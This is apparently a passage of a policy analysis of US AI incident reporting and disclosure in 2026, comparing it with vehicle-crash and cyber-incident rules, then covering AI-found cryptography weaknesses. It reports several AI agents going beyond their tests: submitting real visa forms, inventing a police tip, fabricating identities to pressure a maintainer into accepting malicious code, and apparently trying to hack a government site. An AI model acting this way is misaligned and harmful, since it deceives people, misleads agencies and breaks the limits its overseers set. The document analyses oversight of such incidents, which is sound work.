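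The explanation seems fairly mundane. Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out tasks on simulated and real websites. In one case it described, a model could not get a practice government form to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, but the description resembles the visa case.

Anthropic found most of these cases in a review of its test transcripts that began in July. It looked first at cybersecurity tests, then at any test in which Claude might have reached the internet. The Philadelphia police tip dates from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages and invented a sighting near the scene of an unsolved murder. The police website's filter marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September during the same review and told the police on 7 October, according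 to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

That was nine days after discovery and more than 11 weeks after the event. The visa applications may have gone unnoticed for much longer. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, dates the first 19 to August 2025, though Curi and colleagues give no year. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the nine days, because shortening the wait before discovery would have required Anthropic to read its transcripts sooner.

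### What the task force told companies to report

On 9 October the task force's leaders issued a statement that applied to every AI company, including those that had not signed the accord. The leaders said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and add safeguards against a repeat. They warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

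The leaders left out most of the details a company's lawyers would need. They did not define an incident or set a minimum level of seriousness. They also did not say how many hours "immediately" allows, or whether the time runs from the event or from its discovery. They told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, but did not give other companies an office to contact or a form to fill in.

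Recent cases show why a definition matters. In the summer, during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic or the institute, if either, would have had to report this to Washington. Developers also can't report incidents they don't know they caused. The research lab Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but it could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though the attempts resembled earlier activity by the company's agents.

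The statement cited no statute, although section 705 of the DPA might have supported a reporting rule with proper definitions. The leaders called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and referred to the president's creation of the task force and to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the accord. But the companies had agreed in the accord to find problems, fix them and tell their boards, not to report incidents to the government. A president also cannot create a duty for private companies merely by setting up a task force.

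They did call the use of government systems "fraudulent", which hints at the law against knowingly making false statements to a federal agency. But nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the model was applying for visas, and that law does not require a company to report its own accidents.

### Michael's warning system and his threat

The task force assigned Michael to turn the October statement into a working system. According to the White House, he will develop ways for developers to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Even a voluntary system could be useful, because if one company discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, officials could warn the others the same day. However, the dates CNA reports from the December meeting do not include one for this system.

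Michael is an awkward choice to run the task force because he wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have to tell him promptly about its worst failures, and the task force has announced no rule against the Pentagon using those reports as evidence for excluding the company from other contracts.

In an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, to check AI companies' behaviour if they did not cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, would have to impose the controls, and it would need a national security reason related to the model. A company's lateness in reporting a minor incident, such as a model filling in the wrong form, would be a weak reason.

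Companies still have reason to take the threat seriously after what happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It may well lead them to report more incidents, but it could also make their staff reluctant to look for incidents that would count against the company, or to describe them frankly in writing.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Federal officials have required incident reports for another kind of automated system since 2021. That June the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers fully automated vehicles and cars with systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA used its power under federal vehicle-safety law to require reports from manufacturers.

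A company had to report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash met one of several criteria, such as a death, an injury needing hospital treatment, an inflated air bag, a car that had to be towed away or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The first report was due one day after the company learned of the crash, and an update ten days after that. Makers of fully automated vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month. Each violation could cost $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of some less serious ones.

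The first results, published in June 2022, gave a count that nobody outside the companies could have produced before the order. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving fully automated vehicles.

The figures did not show that Teslas were more dangerous, because NHTSA had no data on how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. The same bias would affect AI incident reports. A developer that searches millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, so a simple count would make the more careful developer look worse.

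NHTSA has also had to check that companies report honestly and on time. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing some reports months late.

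The Cruise case suggests that the October statement lacks a specific reporting requirement. Prosecutors could compare Cruise's report with a requirement to describe the crash. If an AI developer sent Michael a vague but truthful paragraph about an escaped agent, it would be hard to say what the developer had left out, because nobody has told developers what to include.

### Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure

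By contrast, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, banking and information technology, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. They have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

If CISA thinks a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, it can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. To encourage companies to be frank, Congress also gave them protections that the Super Intelligence Force does not offer. The public cannot obtain the reports under FOIA, and regulators generally cannot punish a company using information they got only from its report.

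The 2022 Act left the details to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Industry groups complained that the proposal was too broad and duplicated other requirements. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and set a new target of May 2026. No one has to comply with the 72-hour duty until a final rule takes effect, so even a reporting law with wide support can take years to compel any reports.

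The rule would also suit AI incidents poorly because it puts the duty to report on the victim. If it covered Hugging Face, that company would have had to report the July break-in, but OpenAI would not. Nobody would have had to report the visa applications, because they did not damage or disrupt the State Department's systems.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | If the company does not report |
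|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 statement | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | No office named | No penalty named |
| 2021 crash order | Listed types of crash with the system in use | One day, now five, for serious crashes | NHTSA | Daily fines |
| 2022 cyber law | Substantial cyber incident at the company itself | 72 hours, once a final rule takes effect | CISA | Subpoena, then a court order |
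| California's frontier-model law | Listed safety incidents, most involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | State emergency services office | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's nine-day delay in telling the Philadelphia police would have exceeded NHTSA's first deadline and the 72-hour limit, but not California's ordinary deadline. The false tip probably wouldn't have been serious enough to require a report in California.

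### A review board without subpoenas

After an incident is reported, someone still has to work out why it happened. From 2022 to 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board did this at the Department of Homeland Security. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021, loosely on the model of the board that investigates plane crashes. Its members were government officials and private security experts. Unlike the plane-crash investigators, they could not issue subpoenas.

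The board's best work was its review of a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read e-mail at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's e-mail. Microsoft cooperated with the review. In its 2024 report, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, later realised that it had no evidence for part of it, and left it uncorrected for months. Microsoft amended it in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

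A body without subpoena power can produce a tough and useful report when the company agrees to talk. Microsoft had strong reasons to talk, since the government was both a victim of the attack and one of its largest customers. A developer with less federal business might have declined. The department had asked Congress to give the board a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act on the request.

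The board also depended on the administration's goodwill. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar weakness, because the president can end it or change its members at any time.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

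The government almost certainly could not enforce the accord as a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing in the published text. But a company can create legal duties for itself by talking publicly about its promises, because other laws punish false statements to customers and investors.

The FTC has the closest precedents. From 2000, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme in which they promised to follow European privacy principles. The FTC treated false claims to be following the programme as deceptive, and brought dozens of cases under Safe Harbor and its successor. One of them, in 2011, ended with Google accepting 20 years of outside privacy audits.

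How this would apply to the accord depends on what a company says. If OpenAI announced on 31 December that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, that would be a false statement of fact. The FTC would have an even stronger case if OpenAI told business customers that the auditor had found its controls effective, when the auditor had warned that agents could still reach the internet. That warning would matter to a customer deciding whether to run the agents on its own systems. But the FTC would have a weak case if the board committee failed to meet in January. A broken promise is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or had implied that it was already doing what it promised, and the companies said only that they would "aim to" hold the meeting.

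Investors would face similar limits. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue a fraud claim against the software company SolarWinds over a security statement on its website, because the statement described specific practices, such as its password rules, that the company allegedly did not follow. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it, because the judges considered such a code aspirational. The accord is currently more like the code of ethics, but a detailed account of a company's controls would be closer to the SolarWinds statement, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the December announcements vague.

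Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic or OpenAI copied its commitments under the accord into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce them, but no federal official could.

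## The December 2026 encryption disclosures

For much of 2026, US officials tried to get information that AI developers preferred to keep private. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, volunteered to the government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. No law plainly required them to report this. Their disclosure also raised the question of whether officials could have made them keep the findings secret.

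### Codes for a future computer

Most secure connections on the internet begin with a public-key method, such as RSA or Diffie-Hellman key exchange. These methods are safe only while nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a very large number, in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could solve these problems quickly, but nobody has yet built one that large.

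Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems, which researchers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. Despite its name, it runs on ordinary computers, so organisations can adopt it now. NIST published the first standards for it in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA creates digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update.

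The change matters before quantum computers arrive because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the government's switch to post-quantum encryption. According to MeriTalk, agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to move the remaining systems.

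### The papers of 30 November

On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of its mathematical research to independent cryptographers and the US government. Rumours started before Anthropic published anything. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) recounts that the Guardian reported on 28 November that AI laboratories were holding findings that could undermine the security of the whole internet. The next day, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such claims.

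Anthropic published four papers late on Monday 30 November. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack beats older methods only on problems far larger than anyone uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against NIST's standards, it would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The group estimated that it would take at least 10³⁰¹ operations.

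The result matters more for the long term, because designers can usually make a code safer by enlarging it, and CIRG said that the security of these codes against a quantum computer would grow much more slowly with size than researchers had believed. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, but still ranked both standards among the strongest available. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in a slower type of lattice code. CIRG expected others to improve the attack, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far less effort.

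### The discoveries the companies did not publish

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named neither the companies nor the systems. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement the same day.

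That evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The eight companies did not mention any threat to existing systems (Simons, *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems*, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was less guarded on social media: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal."

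OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their part on 5 December, two days after they and the other signatories of the White House Accord met officials. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

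| | Anthropic's papers | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly others |
| Concern | Two new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Danger today | None in practice | Not "immediate and widespread", according to the agencies |
| Made public | Full papers | Neither the methods nor the names of the affected systems |
| Outside checks | Open to everyone | Governments; no public review |

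Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises reports based on the Financial Times. Nobody has publicly confirmed which methods it weakens, how much easier it makes attacks, or whether the two companies found the same flaw.

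The NSA's guidance is poor evidence that anyone has weakened the encryption methods it covers. The agency told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods that are common elsewhere. But Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency currently approves none of those methods for such networks and does not claim that anyone has weakened them.

### "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread"

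In its own statement, the NSA said the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It also signed the joint statement, in which the three agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statements can both be true, because a threat could cause serious harm without being both immediate and widespread. The joint statement does not rule out a weakness that a few well-equipped spies could exploit now, or one that anybody could exploit in ten years.

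The statements also had different audiences. The NSA addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, such as military command networks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Some equipment in these systems is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, so the NSA had reason to press vendors that month even without a new discovery.

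The joint statement was for everyone else. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, it covers industries including finance, communications, energy and healthcare, and sets no timetable or technical requirements. A stronger warning might have frightened those industries' customers without helping engineers work out what to fix.

### Who decided what to disclose

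Anthropic gave outside experts two weeks with the lattice papers and then published them in full. One of the experts, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, later asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). He had felt obliged to reassure cryptocurrency owners himself. Anthropic could have said on the Saturday that its forthcoming papers threatened no system in use. But a broader assurance that its models had found nothing of practical concern would have been misleading if the company already knew of the other weaknesses.

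The companies say they "promptly" told the government about those weaknesses and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop similar attacks. Axios read the 5 December statement as an attempt to calm fears and coordinate the public message, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said who made the final decisions on disclosure, or who chose the outsiders who were briefed, such as Prince.

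The NSA also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. In the version HeadTopics summarises, the agency wanted the companies to limit such work to small teams that coordinated closely with it.

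The companies did not mention a request in their statement. They wrote in the present tense about testing their models on cryptography, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing, which seems likely, although the companies could have paused some of the work.

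### Could officials have demanded the findings?

If the companies had kept the discoveries secret, the government would not have learned of them through most existing reporting schemes. The Super Intelligence Force's October notice uses the term "incident" without defining it, and a mathematical discovery is not obviously one. Under the accord, companies report only to their own boards.

Section 705 of the DPA, which was in force throughout November, would have been the best tool. Defence contractors rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, so questions about its weaknesses fit a study of the defence industry better than questions about pathogens do. A congressional committee could also have issued a subpoena. But officials would first have had to suspect there was something to ask about, and then wait weeks for an answer.

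The companies had their own reasons to come forward. They use the affected cryptography and now plan to replace it in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. Anthropic had also promised in June to work with officials on security risks, and Lutnick had reserved the right to restore export controls if the company broke its commitments. That promise gave Anthropic a further reason not to surprise the government, though no public evidence shows that it prompted the report.

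### Could officials have ordered silence?

Officials cannot classify a private discovery simply by marking it secret. Executive Order 13526, the classification order that President Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. Control means the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so Anthropic did not give up control of its findings by sending the NSA a copy. President Carter's 1978 order more explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the work revealed secrets that the researcher had already received.

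The NSA can still classify its own analysis. If its staff worked out which military radios the weaknesses exposed, their list would be government information, and an Anthropic employee with a security clearance who saw it would have to keep it secret. The government could also pay for the next stage of research under a classified contract and then classify the results. Leonard Adleman feared this in 1980, when the NSA offered to fund his work. Such a contract would be easier to arrange with teams that had coordinated closely with the agency, but nobody has reported one.

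Prosecutors might instead use a 1950 law that makes it a crime to publish classified information about governments' codes. Under that law, information is classified if an agency has specifically designated it for limited distribution for national security reasons. An official could claim to have designated the companies' findings, but a court would probably hesitate to let an agency create a crime by labelling research it had never owned. The government is not known to have tried this against independent researchers.

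Patent secrecy orders would be no help unless one of the companies applied for a patent, and neither is known to have done so.

Export controls might work better while the findings stay unpublished. The control list already covers software and technology for breaking codes, so OpenAI might need a licence to send such material to an engineer abroad. The rules exempt published material and basic research that scientists are free to publish, but the companies may have lost both exemptions by agreeing to keep their methods secret.

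Using the same rules to stop publication would revive the argument in J. A. Meyer's 1977 letter, which Justice Department lawyers rejected in 1978. Officials could put more pressure on the companies by requiring a licence for foreign staff to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could then publish its existing results but would have trouble continuing the research.

### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

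Congress has given officials a power over nuclear weapons information that they lack over cryptography. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of their fuel, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the Act covers an idea from the moment someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. The Attorney General can ask a court to block disclosure of the data.

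The government did so in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, but in March the federal trial judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help another country develop one sooner.

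Warren had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He considered a bomb design more dangerous than a history, and noted that this time the government had a specific statute to rely on. He also reasoned that wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish would do less harm than wrongly allowing publication, which could contribute to a nuclear war.

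That September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

A judge asked to suppress a paper on encryption would have no such statute to rely on, because Inman's attempt to get one failed. The government would have to meet the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case, probably by proving that publication would cause grave and immediate harm. The agencies' assurance of 2 December would weaken its case. They could answer that they had judged the danger while the methods were secret, and that publication would give those methods to every criminal. A judge might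 well accept that argument if the paper contained a complete, working attack.

Congress could extend the idea of restricted data to cryptography. The case is in one respect stronger than it was for bombs, because someone with a bomb design still needs uranium and factories, whereas exploiting a flaw in a code may require only computers. But the people who have to replace the code need to know that it is weak, and two companies have already found weaknesses separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that the weaknesses exist but withheld the methods, betting that defenders will finish upgrading before someone else works them out. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the key exchange in even their most important systems, while in 1979 the government kept Morland's article out of print for about six months before Hansen's letter appeared.
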